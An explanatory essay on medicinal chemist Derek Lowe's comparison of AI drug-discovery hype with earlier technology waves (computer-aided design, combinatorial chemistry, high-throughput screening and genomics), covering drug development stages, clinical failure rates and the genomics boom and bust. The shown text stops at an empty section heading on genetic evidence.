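# Derek Lowe's comparison of AI drug-discovery hype with earlier technology waves

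## Who Derek Lowe is and how drugs are discovered

Derek Lowe is an American medicinal chemist, someone who designs and makes molecules that might become drugs, and a widely read writer on the pharmaceutical industry, where he has worked since 1989. In that time, drug companies have spent heavily on a series of technologies whose backers expected them to transform the search for medicines. These include computer models for choosing which molecules to make, combinatorial chemistry (making very large sets of compounds by joining building blocks in many combinations), high-throughput screening (automated testing of such sets) and genomics (the study of whole sets of genes). Artificial intelligence is the newest. Lowe has seen enthusiasm for such technologies rise and collapse before, and he expects at least part of that pattern to repeat with AI.

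Lowe earned his doctorate in organic chemistry at Duke University in 1988. After a research year in Germany, he joined Schering-Plough in New Jersey in the autumn of 1989 and worked on schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. According to Hendrix College, where he earned his first degree, he worked at Bayer in Connecticut from 1997, on diabetes, metabolic disorders and cancer, and joined Vertex Pharmaceuticals in the Boston area after Bayer closed its North American research operations. He is now one of the directors of chemical biology therapeutics at Novartis, the Swiss drug company. Since 2002 he has written a blog, In the Pipeline, which the journal Science publishes, and he has a column in Chemistry World, the magazine of the Royal Society of Chemistry. He tells interviewers that he speaks for himself and not for his employer. His first-hand experience is in early laboratory research,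 mostly on small molecules, the sort of drug that often comes as a pill. He follows clinical trials and machine learning as a well-informed observer.

Lowe made the comparison most plainly in an interview with The Chain (2025), a podcast about protein engineering. He said that computational chemistry and computer-based drug design have gone through "cycles of enthusiasm and anger" for thirty years, beginning for him with the computer-aided design group at his first employer, and that today's AI companies would likely go the same way. Lowe himself therefore compares AI to earlier computational methods. His columns on combinatorial chemistry and genomics predate the AI boom, so comparing those waves to AI extends his argument. "I'm not a skeptic, I like the stuff," he told the podcast, and said he sounds negative only next to "the outer fringes of the hype". On BioCentury's *Derek Lowe Unplugged*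 he called himself "a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist".

He is also wary of easy pessimism. Most drug projects fail, so a person who always says that nothing will work will be right 90% of the time, but Lowe thinks this does nobody any good. Lazy uses of his own comparison are just as unhelpful. The disappointments of earlier technologies are weak evidence about a new one unless one can explain why they disappointed, which requires knowing what it takes to make a drug.

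### From target to approved drug

A project normally begins with a target, which is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers pick it because they think blocking, activating or removing it will change the course of a disease. They may have good evidence, such as patients who carry a mutation in the gene for that protein, or fairly weak evidence, such as an effect in mice.

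Next they need a hit, a compound that shows activity against the target in a first test. Companies often look for hits in a compound library, a collection of compounds kept or made for testing. A typical hit is a poor drug. It binds weakly, binds to a dozen other proteins, or breaks down in the liver within minutes. If the chemists judge it worth improving, it becomes a lead.

Improving the lead is the medicinal chemist's main job. Chemists change the molecule, test the new compound, and use the result to decide what to change next. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, an explainer on Substack, lists what they have to get right in the same molecule: potency and selectivity, absorption, distribution, breakdown and clearance, a margin of safety, and a form that a factory can make and that will keep. A change that helps one property may ruin another, and the effects are hard to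 foresee. Chemists talk about the "magic methyl", and Lowe has seen the addition of a single methyl group, one carbon with three hydrogens, make a compound a hundred times more potent. Peter Coveney, a computational chemist, told the radio programme Science Friday that teams commonly concentrate so hard on hitting the target that they start to worry about everything else rather late.

The resulting compound is called a candidate. The company tests it in cells and animals, then asks the regulator for permission to give it to people. Three phases of trials follow, and *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a medical review, describes their usual form. In Phase I, doctors give rising doses to a small number of people, generally healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. In Phase II, they give the drug to patients with the disease, still in small trials, to look for first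 evidence of benefit and find the dose. In Phase III, larger groups of patients take the intended dose to establish whether the benefit is real. If the drug gets through these trials, the company applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

Testing in humans takes eight to ten of the average 14 years needed to develop a drug, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, and the industry spends about $6.1 billion on research and development for each new drug. That figure includes the money spent on drugs that fail.

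*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for difficult cancer targets, notes that Phase I trials mainly test whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. Phase II tests the idea that acting on the target will help patients. A molecule can affect its target protein exactly as intended and still not make patients better.

Most drug candidates that get through Phase I don't get through Phase II. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023: 47% of drug programs got through Phase I, 28% of those got through Phase II, 55% of those got through Phase III, and 92% of those that companies then filed for approval reached the market. At these rates, about 6.7 of every 100 candidates entering Phase I become drugs.

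### Lowe's ranking of the questions

In the podcast interview, Lowe ranked a medicinal chemist's problems by difficulty. The most immediate is which molecule to make next and how to make it. The next is how potent the compound needs to be, and how selective, meaning how strongly it must prefer its target to other proteins. It is harder to know whether the target is the right one for the disease, and harder still to know whether the company should be working on that disease at all. His example was Alzheimer's, where research is slow and enormously expensive and nobody knows the cause. He said AI would not help with that or with the "other big questions". He had also given BioCentury a rule of thumb that AI's ability to solve a problem is almost inversely proportional to how much the industry wants it solved.

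Even the easiest of these is difficult. Lowe said in September 2025 that a program could in principle use the whole literature of organic chemistry to produce a recipe for any molecule. But he thought the literature was too disorganised and biased for this, and that chemists might have to repeat much of the published work under controlled conditions to get data fit for training. This is the part of his account most likely to become outdated.

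A reader can use this ranking to judge a new technology by which problems it helps with. A machine that makes thousands of compounds gives chemists more molecules to try. Software that proposes molecules to fit a known protein does much the same, but more selectively. A method that links genes to diseases is meant to help choose the target. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at small companies whose drugs in trials had verified AI involvement. The largest share had used AI to design the molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Smaller shares had used it to find the target, or to choose the disease or the group of patients. So companies are trying AI on Lowe's harder questions, but most of the effort is still on the easier ones.

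The ranking is not strict. A clean, selective molecule is often the best way to find out whether a target matters, so a tool for making better molecules can help indirectly with the choice of target. Lowe's interviewer, Christopher Bahl, who runs the company AI Proteins, did not accept that the big questions would stay with humans. He could picture language models giving world-expert advice within five to ten years. Lowe said he could imagine it too, but saw no sign of it in the models of the time.

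### How many candidates fail

The target matters because most drug candidates that enter human trials never become approved drugs. Lowe puts this failure rate at about 85%, which is close to the figure for large companies. Schuhmacher and colleagues, one of whom works at Novartis, counted 2,092 active ingredients in trials at 18 leading companies between 2006 and 2022, and 274 new drugs that the FDA approved. The average company got 14.3% of its candidates approved, so nearly 86% failed. Approval rates ranged from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. The rate for all the companies combined was lower, at 13.1%, because some of the biggest did worse than average. These rates are approvals divided by candidates, and some candidates were still in trials when the count ended.

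Most other recent counts put the success rate lower. The same paper lists earlier estimates of 7.9%, 10.4% and 10.8%, and Norstella's figure is 6.7%. Part of the gap arises because several of these studies include hundreds of small biotech companies. Lowe himself gave a failure rate of 85% to 95% in one older column. In another, *Drug discovery is an inherently risky business*, he put cancer and brain drugs near the top of that range and heart drugs in the mid-80s. His 85% is a fair figure for a company like Novartis but optimistic for the industry as a whole.

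*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered drug failure rates from 25 publications going back to 1963. The average was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1970s and 1980s, rose to 88% in the 1990s and has stayed near 91% since. Several of the paper's authors belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that present methods fail, but the rates come from other people's studies. The rise overlaps with the arrival of combinatorial chemistry, high-throughput screening and genomics. That doesn't show that the technologies caused it, because the older figures rest on small surveys and the newer ones on large databases, and companies have moved into harder diseases. Still, the averages show no sign of a revolution in drug discovery. Roland reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were the same as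 the year before.

Lowe overstated his case when he told the podcast that "80 something percent of the time" the target turns out to be wrong. That would mean almost every failure came from choosing the wrong target, which the evidence doesn't support. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, which include toxicity and poor behaviour in the body as well as lack of benefit. Of 85 failures, roughly 65 are biological, and wrong targets account for some of those. (The true number of biological failures may be a little higher, since the paper counts undisclosed reasons as non-biological.) Lowe's next remark, that some failures come from toxicity and "a lot" from bad targets, is easier to defend.

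### More candidates or better ones

Lowe says that 85% of drug candidates fail in trials. If, for example, 100 candidates enter trials, 15 become drugs at that rate. To get 30, the industry could double the number of candidates or lower the failure rate to 70%.

| | Candidates | Failure rate | Approved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 85% | 15 | 85 |
| Twice as many candidates | 200 | 85% | 30 | 170 |
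| Fewer failures | 100 | 70% | 30 | 70 |

Both options in the table produce thirty new drugs, but the first means paying for 170 failures and the second for 70. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that failures already account for roughly three quarters of research and development costs. The table also makes the first option look better than it is, because it leaves out the queue for trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a toll booth with a single slow lane, and AI-designed candidates to sports cars that reach it sooner but then wait with everyone else.

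Small improvements in the failure rate also compound. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay calculates that cutting failures by a fifth at every step of discovery, say from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. This is an optimistic case, because it requires improving about eight such steps in a row.

The effect of a new technology depends heavily on which phase of trials it improves. At Norstella's rates, 6.7 candidates in 100 succeed. If a new technology improved molecules enough for all of them to pass Phase I, and nothing else changed, that number would rise to about 14. Raising the Phase II rate from 28% to 60% would have about the same effect, and a perfect record in Phase II would bring the number to nearly 24. The Phase I estimate is also generous, because it assumes that the extra candidates that pass are as likely to work in patients as the ones that would have passed anyway.

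## Computer-aided design, combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening

### Computer-aided design

*Tantalising technology* (Lowe, 2015) traces computer-aided drug design to Cyrus Levinthal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1964 became, as far as anyone can tell, the first person to display a protein's three-dimensional structure on a computer screen. He hoped to find drugs by docking, or fitting small molecules into the protein on the screen, but he seems to have learned quickly that this was much harder than it looked. In October 1981, Fortune magazine ran a cover story on Merck's work designing drugs by computer and called it the next industrial revolution.

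Lowe entered the industry in 1989, eight years after that cover, and thinks he arrived close to the peak of the enthusiasm. His employer had filled a room with Evans and Sutherland graphics workstations and put a sign on the door reading CADD, for computer-assisted drug design. The medicinal chemists across the hall put up their own sign reading BADD, for brain-assisted drug design. The joke reflected a serious argument, because some of the new computational departments and companies were more or less telling the older chemists that they had come to replace them.

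In 1998 The Harvard Crimson's *Start Ups at Cutting Edge of Science* explained the promise by comparing drug design to locksmithing. If you know the exact shape of a lock, you can cut a key from scratch, and if you know the exact shape of a protein, you should be able to design a molecule that blocks it. The company in the article was Vertex, where Lowe later worked. Chemists call this kind of drug design structure-based or rational design. They usually get the protein's shape from X-ray crystallography, which means growing crystals of the protein and working out where its atoms are from how they scatter X-rays.

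In 2025, the host of The Chain asked Lowe about an AI bubble. Lowe said that computer-assisted design didn't work out in the early 1990s, that everyone got upset, and that it then came back and failed again more than once.

Taken literally, this is too harsh. Kubinyi (1999), in *Chance Favors the Prepared Mind*, lists several drugs that came out of structure-based design. Saquinavir, indinavir, ritonavir and nelfinavir block HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. They reached patients between 1995 and 1997, and the glaucoma drug dorzolamide arrived in 1995. The blood-pressure drug captopril is older. Its designers at Squibb didn't have the structure of their target, so they worked from a related enzyme and turned a very weak starting compound into one about 30,000 times more potent.

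Computer-aided design helped produce the flu drug zanamivir, which blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that helps new virus particles leave the infected cell. Researchers in Australia had the enzyme's structure and a molecule that weakly blocked it. They used a program called GRID, which calculates where on a protein a given chemical group would bind well. The program predicted that a guanidino group, which carries a positive charge, would fit at one position on the molecule, close to two negatively charged groups on the enzyme. The chemists made that compound, zanamivir, and it bound about 10,000 times more tightly than the original molecule. Regulators approved it in 1999.

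In these successes, the target was an enzyme with a well-defined pocket and a fairly clear role in the disease. Crystallographers had also done an enormous amount of experimental work. Louise Johnson, writing in about 1994 in IUCr's *Structure-Based Drug Design*, reported at least 140 HIV protease structures with a bound inhibitor. For zanamivir and captopril, the designers also started from a molecule that already bound. The computer helped them choose the next change, but chemists still had to make the compound and test it. The optimists down the hall from Lowe had expected more from computers, either to compute their way to a drug or at least to rank the chemists' ideas reliably enough to save everyone time.

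Lowe explained why that is so difficult in a 2019 Chemistry World column. A drug and its target both sit in water, and the drug usually has to displace some water molecules before it can bind. Displacing a single one may help or hurt binding, and the energy involved can turn a potent compound into an inactive one. Small errors matter because binding strength depends exponentially on energy. The relation is ΔG = RT ln K, where ΔG is the energy of binding, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K is the concentration of drug at which half the target is occupied. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the predicted K wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of about 4 makes it wrong by a factor of a thousand. Proteins also move, so a realistic model has to get these energies right in frame after frame, and Lowe warned that an inaccurate simulation offers "new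 chances to be deceived 30 times a second".

Tight binding isn't enough to make a compound a useful drug. Johnson described how chemists used the structure of thymidylate synthase, a cancer target, to develop strong inhibitors. Some of these stopped tumour cells from growing, but may not have done so by blocking that enzyme. She also had high hopes for DMP 323, an HIV protease inhibitor from DuPont Merck that bound extremely tightly and was well absorbed. It was in Phase I when she wrote, but it is not among the four HIV protease inhibitors that Kubinyi lists as reaching patients.

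Some of the anger Lowe describes came from overselling. An investor writing in LifeSciVC's *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (2017) complained of "snake-oil charlatans" and of models fitted too closely to old data. Such a model makes an impressive case study because it would have found a known drug much faster than the chemists did, but this is poor evidence that it can find an unknown one. Lowe thinks the customers share the blame, since many of them had mostly sold the technology to themselves. He wrote in 2015 that the field's main public relations problem is that it "always looks like it's just about to work".

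He was just as critical of people who decide that it never will. In the same column he called the cycles of boom and bust "tiny wiggles in an ascending line", a kinder judgment than the one he gave on the podcast ten years later. Chemists now use protein structures and docking routinely. In *There's room for a little randomness in drug development*, Lowe (2017) accepted that most of a project should be as rational as possible, provided that 5–10% of the compounds were made because they were odd. If his 2015 view is right, the comparison with computer-aided design implies that AI will disappoint investors but still bring slow, real improvement.

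### Combinatorial chemistry

Computational chemists wanted to make fewer, better-chosen compounds, while combinatorial chemists wanted to make as many as they could. According to the Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker, the German chemical society, drug companies in the 1990s were spending more on research but getting fewer new drugs approved, and making many more compounds looked like a remedy.

The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Combinatorial Chemistry*, an introduction for students, traces the method to the American chemist Robert Merrifield in the 1960s. In its simpler form, robots make several hundred related compounds side by side, about two milligrams of each. A technique called split-and-mix produced the very large collections of compounds.

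Suppose chemists want every combination of three building blocks, with 20 choices for each. They divide a batch of tiny plastic beads among 20 vessels and attach a different block to the beads in each vessel. Then they mix all the beads together, divide them into 20 portions again and attach a different second block to each portion. After a third round, the beads carry 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different compounds, and the chemists have run only 60 reactions. Making the compounds separately, at three reactions each, would take 24,000 reactions. A fourth round adds 20 more reactions and brings the total to 160,000 compounds.

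The drawback is that nobody knows which compound is on which bead. After the third round, each vessel holds 400 compounds that share only their last building block. If a vessel's contents show activity, someone has to find out which of the 400 is responsible, or whether several weak ones together produce the effect.

Lowe described this wave in a column called "The quiet comeback of 'combi-chem'". It probably dates from around 2010, judging by its position in Chemistry World's *All articles by Derek Lowe*, so he wasn't writing about today's AI companies. Lowe recalled that someone had seriously tried to persuade him that combinatorial chemistry would entirely replace medicinal chemistry as people then practised it. The argument rested on the numbers and seemed hard to refute. New companies sold access to gigantic libraries, along with "a powerful sense" that any company which didn't buy was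 missing out. A research director could go on screening the same old collection or buy hundreds of thousands of compounds that nobody had ever tested.

In Otrompke's *Medicinal chemistry makes a comeback*, the medicinal chemist Umesh Desai recalled that the industry had expected to come up with a molecule every two months.

Very little came of it. Lowe's main explanation is that the new libraries produced fewer hits than the collections medicinal chemists had built up over the years. Many of those hits then vanished on retesting, because the compounds weren't as clean as the sellers had promised. Some impurity is expected, since if each of three reactions converts 90% of the material, only 73% of the product is the intended compound. Many wells also held mixtures, which the sellers had at first presented as a feature.

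The hits that survived were often large, ugly molecules that no chemist wanted to work on. Compounds nearly always grow as chemists improve them, so a hit that already has a molecular weight of 500 leaves no room to add atoms. In a column on "compound bloat", Lowe wrote that chemists are happy with a molecular weight in the 300s, used to the 400s and increasingly nervous in the 500s.

Large compound libraries were less of an advantage than they seemed. In a 2014 column, Lowe's best guess was that there are 10^60 plausible compounds with a molecular weight up to 500. Libraries of a million and a billion compounds are both tiny by comparison, so which compounds a library contains matters far more than how many. Scannell (2012), in *Searching chemical space*, makes a related point with the game of twenty questions. A drug search in the 1970s or 1980s involved at most about 1,000 molecules, but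 chemists chose each one based on earlier results. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million, since 2^20 is just over a million, whereas testing a million compounds all at once makes no use of such feedback.

Sorafenib, a cancer drug, is the usual example of an approved drug from combinatorial chemistry. Most of the combinatorial chemistry companies had to find other work. The science writer Patricia Dimond described how ArQule used what it had learned in the parallel chemistry business to look for its own cancer drugs. Its lead candidate, tivantinib, later failed in Phase III.

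Ordinary chemists kept the useful parts of combinatorial chemistry. In 2003 Eduard Felder, a combinatorial chemist, wrote that the anxiety over who was a "combinatorial" chemist and who was a "traditional" one had finally subsided. Traditional chemists were making compounds in parallel, and combinatorial chemists were designing their libraries more carefully and caring less about their size.

Huge libraries also came back once chemists could identify the individual compounds in a mixture. To make a DNA-encoded library, they attach a short piece of DNA each time they add a building block, so each compound carries a tag that records how it was made. *DNA-Encoded Chemical Libraries* (Neri and Lerner, 2018) calls these tags "amplifiable identification barcodes", because a laboratory can copy a minute amount of DNA until there is enough to read. *How to do a DNA-encoded library selection* (CureFFI,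 2016) describes the procedure. Researchers expose the protein to the whole library at once, sequence the DNA that stays with the protein, and look for tags that are more common there than in the original mixture.

This allows enormous libraries. GSK's was 500,000 times the size of its ordinary screening collection of 2 million compounds, or a trillion compounds, according to Scientific American's *DNA Tags Help the Hunt for Drugs*. But the old lesson about numbers seems to hold. In *Does Size Matter in DEL Screening?*, X-Chem, a company that sells these screens, looked at 100 programmes its clients had licensed. It counted five clinical candidates and found that its larger libraries had not been more productive. The analysis uses X-Chem's own data, and the company has some interest in the answer because it competes with firms that advertise their library size. The complaint about big, greasy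 hits has returned too, although X-Chem's *Focusing on building blocks and properties is the best way* blames poor library design.

Lowe liked the revival. He suggested "this time it'll work!" as its slogan, and added that perhaps it would and that it was certainly worth finding out. He was even more enthusiastic about a Swiss method that uses paired DNA strands to find two weak binders that can sit on a protein side by side. In BioCentury's *The Power of Two*, he called joining two 100-micromolar compounds to get a 10-nanomolar one "tremendously exciting". In the ideal case, binding energies add, so binding constants multiply, and 10^-4 × 10^-4 is 10^-8, or 10 nanomolar. Chemists still have to link the two compounds without weakening how either one binds.

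DNA-encoded libraries have since become a source of training data for machine learning, a use that nobody was promoting in the 1990s. Researchers at Google and X-Chem trained a neural network on the results of screening these libraries and used it to pick out new hits, as they describe in Google Research's *Unlocking the "Chemome" with DNA-Encoded Chemistry and Machine Learning*.

### High-throughput screening

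High-throughput screening, which exposed the weakness of the combinatorial libraries, was itself heavily promoted. Few companies in the late 1980s tested more than 10,000 compounds against a target, according to Scrip, a pharmaceutical news service. OSI, a biotechnology company, persuaded large drug companies that automation would improve their chances. It signed eight alliances with them from 1986, and seven were still receiving money when Scrip described them. OSI's record of selling screens was impressive, but we can't tell from it how many drugs the screens produced.

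A screen needs an assay, a test that gives a measurable signal, often light, when a compound affects the target. Robots put a tiny amount of each compound into its own well on a plastic plate, typically one with 384 wells, and add the target. An instrument then reads every well. A collection of a million compounds, which Scannell gives as typical for a large company, fills about 2,600 plates. Researchers retest the compounds that look active and try to work out which results are real.

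Sorting the results is hard because real hits are rare. Suppose that 100 compounds in a million act on the target, and that the assay detects 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The screen then produces 80 real hits and about 5,000 false ones. A bigger library of the same quality produces more of both, in the same proportion. Dunlap, in *Critics of high-throughput screening ask*, reports the objection that building a bigger haystack may not be the best way to find needles. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Historical perspective of high throughput screening* describes the attempt to improve screening with vast combinatorial libraries as largely unsuccessful.

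Lowe has criticized screening less than combinatorial chemistry. In his combi-chem column he describes it mainly as the test that the new libraries failed, and in his column on compound bloat he treats it as the normal way to begin a project. He still expects the results to include leftovers from earlier projects, oddities that no one remembers buying and compounds that hit half of all assays whatever the target. With luck, there are also a few attractive molecules that the company hasn't already worked on exhaustively.

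Lowe devoted another column to "frequent hitters", compounds that register as hits in many different screens. Some chemists want to keep them because screens are meant to find hits, and an unselective compound may be good enough for studying a protein in the laboratory. Lowe would rather exclude them. A compound that binds to many proteins in a test will probably bind to many more in a patient, and some react chemically with the protein instead of fitting it. He regards one notorious class, the rhodanines, as "guilty until proven innocent", and doubts that many of the published results on them would hold up if their selectivity were properly checked.

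Chemists have also changed how they rank the remaining hits. Lowe describes ligand efficiency, which is roughly potency on a logarithmic scale divided by molecular weight. A compound that binds at 1 nanomolar and has a molecular weight of 650 has a potency of 9 and an efficiency of about 0.014. One that binds at 1 micromolar and has a molecular weight of 250 has a potency of 6 and an efficiency of about 0.024. The second compound is a thousand times weaker but is still the better starting point, because chemists can add to it.

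Of the three technologies, screening came closest to what its promoters promised, at least as a routine tool. *Hitting difficult targets*, a blog post by the contract research company Sygnature Discovery, calls it the biggest source of molecules entering clinical trials but concedes that it hasn't had the predicted impact. OpenEye's *Curing pharma avoiding hype based science* is harsher, and includes screening, combinatorial chemistry and human genomics in a list of "scientific snake oil". OpenEye, which sells molecular modelling software, does not name computer-aided design among its examples.

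The cost of a new drug kept rising throughout. In *Beyond the hype*, published in Drug Target Review in 2025, Thibault Géoui, a structural biologist with about 20 years in and around drug research, wrote that combinatorial chemistry let chemists make 800 times more molecules a year and that screening capacity rose a thousandfold. By his figures, the cost of developing a drug has still doubled about every nine years since the 1950s and is now around 100 times higher, after inflation. Géoui argues that companies automated one step at a time, which moved the bottleneck to another step. Making and testing far more molecules wasn't enough to make drugs cheaper, but the rise in cost doesn't show that the technologies were useless, because regulators have also become more demanding and new drugs have to improve on good old ones.

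## Genomics after the Human Genome Project

Combinatorial chemistry and screening gave chemists more molecules to test against a target. Genomics companies offered to find the targets, which Lowe considers a harder problem.

The Human Genome Project, a public programme formally begun in 1990, set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA and locate the genes, most of which carry instructions for making proteins. On 26 June 2000, with a rough draft finished, President Bill Clinton said at the White House that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Tony Blair, speaking by satellite, ranked the achievement above the discovery of antibiotics, according to PBS NewsHour. Francis Collins, who led the project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years after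 that, and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in 15 or 20 years, according to the New York Times, as quoted in *More on the Genomics Gartner Hype Cycle* (2013).

### The trade in genes

By then, companies had been selling drug companies access to genes for most of a decade. They aimed to sequence the genes faster than the public project could and patent them. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) describes an early attempt by the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert, who failed to raise the money in 1987. Five years later, investors were keen. The biologist Craig Venter left government research to set up a sequencing institute, and its commercial partner, Human Genome Sciences, sold SmithKline Beecham early access to the results for $125 million. Incyte sold subscriptions to a gene database. Millennium Pharmaceuticals, founded in 1993, sold targets to drug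 companies.

Keith Robison joined Millennium soon after his doctorate and described the work there in *Ah, them gold rush days!* (2009), a reply to a piece on the genomics bubble that Lowe had published the day before. Cells copy the genes they are using into short-lived messages, and Millennium sequenced fragments of those messages. Robison wrote software that compared the fragments with known genes and sorted them into families, such as ion channels and cell-surface receptors, that drug companies already knew how to work on.

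Nobody knew which gene patents would hold up in court, and Millennium feared that a rival's patent might stop it from using its own discoveries, so it applied for patents on nearly everything. Robison was an inventor on between 120 and 140 applications, largely because he had written the program that found the genes. He thinks the industry would have saved a great deal if the patent office had required applicants to show what a gene caused.

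Most of Millennium's contracts were exclusive only within one area of medicine, so the company tried to sell each gene several times. It might offer the same gene to Eli Lilly for heart disease, Roche for metabolic disease and AstraZeneca for inflammation.

Millennium's largest deal was with Bayer, where Lowe was then working. In September 1998 Millennium agreed to deliver 225 targets over five years. Welch reported in BioWorld that Bayer would pay up to $368.4 million in fees, or about $1.6 million a target, plus $96.6 million for roughly 14% of Millennium's shares. The average genomics deal at the time was worth $39 million. One analyst told Welch that a company without a stake in genomics would become "a dinosaur and functionally extinct", much the same fear that had led companies to buy combinatorial libraries.

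The plan also depended on the previous wave of technology. Millennium would pick proteins that were easy to screen, gather evidence that they might matter in a disease, and set up the tests. Bayer would screen its compound library and quickly get hits. The companies would then use the hits to check whether the protein played a part in the disease. Robison said Millennium's overconfidence in genomics matched Bayer's overconfidence in chemistry. Setting up the tests was long and painful, and the plan to use the hits to check the targets largely disappeared.

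### Why a gene is not yet a target

Bayer needed that last step because researchers can tell little from a gene's sequence about what its protein does in the body. GlaxoSmithKline compared the genome to a dictionary that lists words without their meanings, according to The Independent's *Biotech stocks slide as reality emerges on genome science*. Alan Bradley, who directed the Sanger Centre, one of the main sequencing laboratories, told the newspaper that scientists knew something about only 5% of genes.

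Knowing that a gene is involved in a disease is still not enough to produce a treatment. Cystic fibrosis should have been an easy case, because faults in a single gene cause it. Gisler and colleagues recount that when researchers found the gene in 1989, they were certain a treatment was close. But the fault leaves patients with too little working protein, so chemists had to find a molecule that makes a defective protein work better, which is usually much harder than blocking one. The first such drug, ivacaftor from Vertex, reached patients in 2012.

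Developing drugs for common diseases is even harder because hundreds of genes may each contribute a little, some of them do essential jobs elsewhere in the body, and it is often unclear whether a drug should increase or decrease a given protein's activity. Duncan (2010) reports in *The great DNA letdown* that most biologists had suspected from the start that the model of one gene, one disease and one drug was too simple. Many drug companies still built their research around that model.

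Lowe made a similar point in June 2010, when the New York Times marked the genome's tenth anniversary with a front-page story on how few cures had come of it. In *Noted*, a blog extract published by The Fortnightly Review, he wrote that the old speeches made a person cringe, citing Clinton's promise and Collins's. Collins had about five years left on his forecast, Lowe wrote, "but I'm not holding my breath". He was counting to 2015, the earlier of Collins's two dates. The later date, 2020, has also passed, and about nine in ten drug candidates still fail.

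Lowe wrote that when the estimated number of genes came out far lower than most people had expected, researchers could already rule out the simplest links from gene to protein to disease. With so few genes, a lot must depend on how cells copy each gene and turn the copies into proteins, and on what those proteins then do. One gene may produce several proteins, each of which may have several jobs. A list of genes is therefore a much less complete guide to disease than the companies' customers had hoped.

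The gene count also embarrassed the sellers. Gisler and colleagues put it at 20,000 to 25,000, but a reader who commented on Robison's post remembered Human Genome Sciences claiming 55,000 genes that nobody else knew about, and Incyte claiming 60,000. Incyte later explained that it had meant alternative forms of genes.

Genomics could also miss good targets. In *Druggability*, Robison (2014) found it "sobering" how few of existing drugs' targets could have been found from genomic data. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), Lowe still named picking targets as part of "the really, really hard stuff" when explaining why he doubted that AI would transform the industry quickly.

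### Boom and bust

Robison called Lowe's 2009 piece "pretty accurate", but thought Lowe had dated the end of the madness too early. He remembered the stock market bubble peaking just before the American elections of November 2000. He was about right for his own company, Millennium, whose market value peaked that month at $17 billion, according to Forbes' *Biotech Battle Scars* (2007). For biotechnology shares in general, Gisler and colleagues found that their index nearly quadrupled from 1998 to a peak on 7 March 2000, crashed, and then passed that peak within the year.

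Millennium was still ambitious after the peak. In December 2001 its chief executive, Mark Levin, told Zacks (2001), in *Medicine's New Millennium*, that he wanted the company to be worth over $100 billion and have five to ten products on the market within five to ten years. The company had already brought in about $2 billion from deals with drug companies.

By November 2002, investors in genomics companies had lost most of their money. Incyte's shares had fallen 73% in a year, from $19.11 to $5.24, and the company was cutting 260 of its 700 jobs. Lashinsky, a columnist for CNN/Money, reported that Millennium was down 76% and Human Genome Sciences 80%. Human Genome Sciences had more cash than its shares were worth, so investors were valuing its genes and drug projects at less than nothing.

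The Icelandic company deCODE Genetics lasted longer but ended worse. It had raised just over $1.1 billion since 1996, and after it went bankrupt, its remaining assets were about to be sold for as little as $14 million, according to BioCentury's *Two Genomic Sagas* (2009). By contrast, Forbes reports that Millennium's venture investors, who bought in before the company went public, made at least 15 times their money.

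The drug companies got little for what they had paid. In September 2001 Millennium said it had found more than 140 targets for Bayer, and Bayer expected a first cancer compound to enter trials by the end of the year, according to BioCentury's *Millennium, Bayer update, expand deal* (2001). Six years later, Forbes reported that Millennium's gene databases had not produced a marketed drug for the company or any partner. Millennium's one big product, the cancer drug Velcade, came from a company it had bought.

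Robison denies that Millennium misled its customers. He says that most of the time, he and his colleagues thought they might be right or might be overestimating by a good deal, and that their partners were "intelligent adults" who could do the same calculations. He never saw anyone who thought they were "fleecing the suckers". Robison has an obvious reason to remember it this way, but he is frank about the waste and his own mistakes, including a day when he worried that Millennium would find every gene and have no work left. His account also fits Lowe's view that many customers for computer-aided design had persuaded themselves of the technology's value.

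Duncan suggests that the obsession with DNA did wider damage by drawing money away from other approaches, and that this may explain why American approvals of new drugs fell from 53 in 1996 to 25 in 2009. That explanation is doubtful because drugs take about 14 years to develop, so work on most of those approved in the 2000s began before the genomics boom or early in it.

Lowe's pieces on genomics predate the AI boom, but a former colleague of Robison's has compared the two directly. Tummino (2024), in *Medicinal Chemistry In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with Levin's $100 billion ambition and only later reveals that Levin wasn't running an AI company. Tummino worked at Millennium in 2001 and is now chief scientific officer of Nimbus Therapeutics, which uses machine learning in its own drug design. He recalls that Millennium laid off 800 people, about a third of its staff, less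 than a year after Levin's interview. Yet he considers genomics a huge success in how scientists work, because they would now struggle without it. It also increased the need for experienced biologists, who had to work out what all the new genes did.

Robison had reached much the same conclusion in 2009. "There are no genomics companies -- yet genomics is everywhere," he wrote. He doubted that anyone would trace a new small-molecule drug directly to a genomics effort of the 1990s, but expected knowledge of the genome to affect virtually every drug from then on. Fierce Biotech's *The big genome payday is still years away* named denosumab, a bone drug, and Benlysta, a lupus drug, as early results of genomic studies. Both are antibodies, so they don't contradict his prediction about small-molecule drugs.

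### Genetic evidence and success in trials

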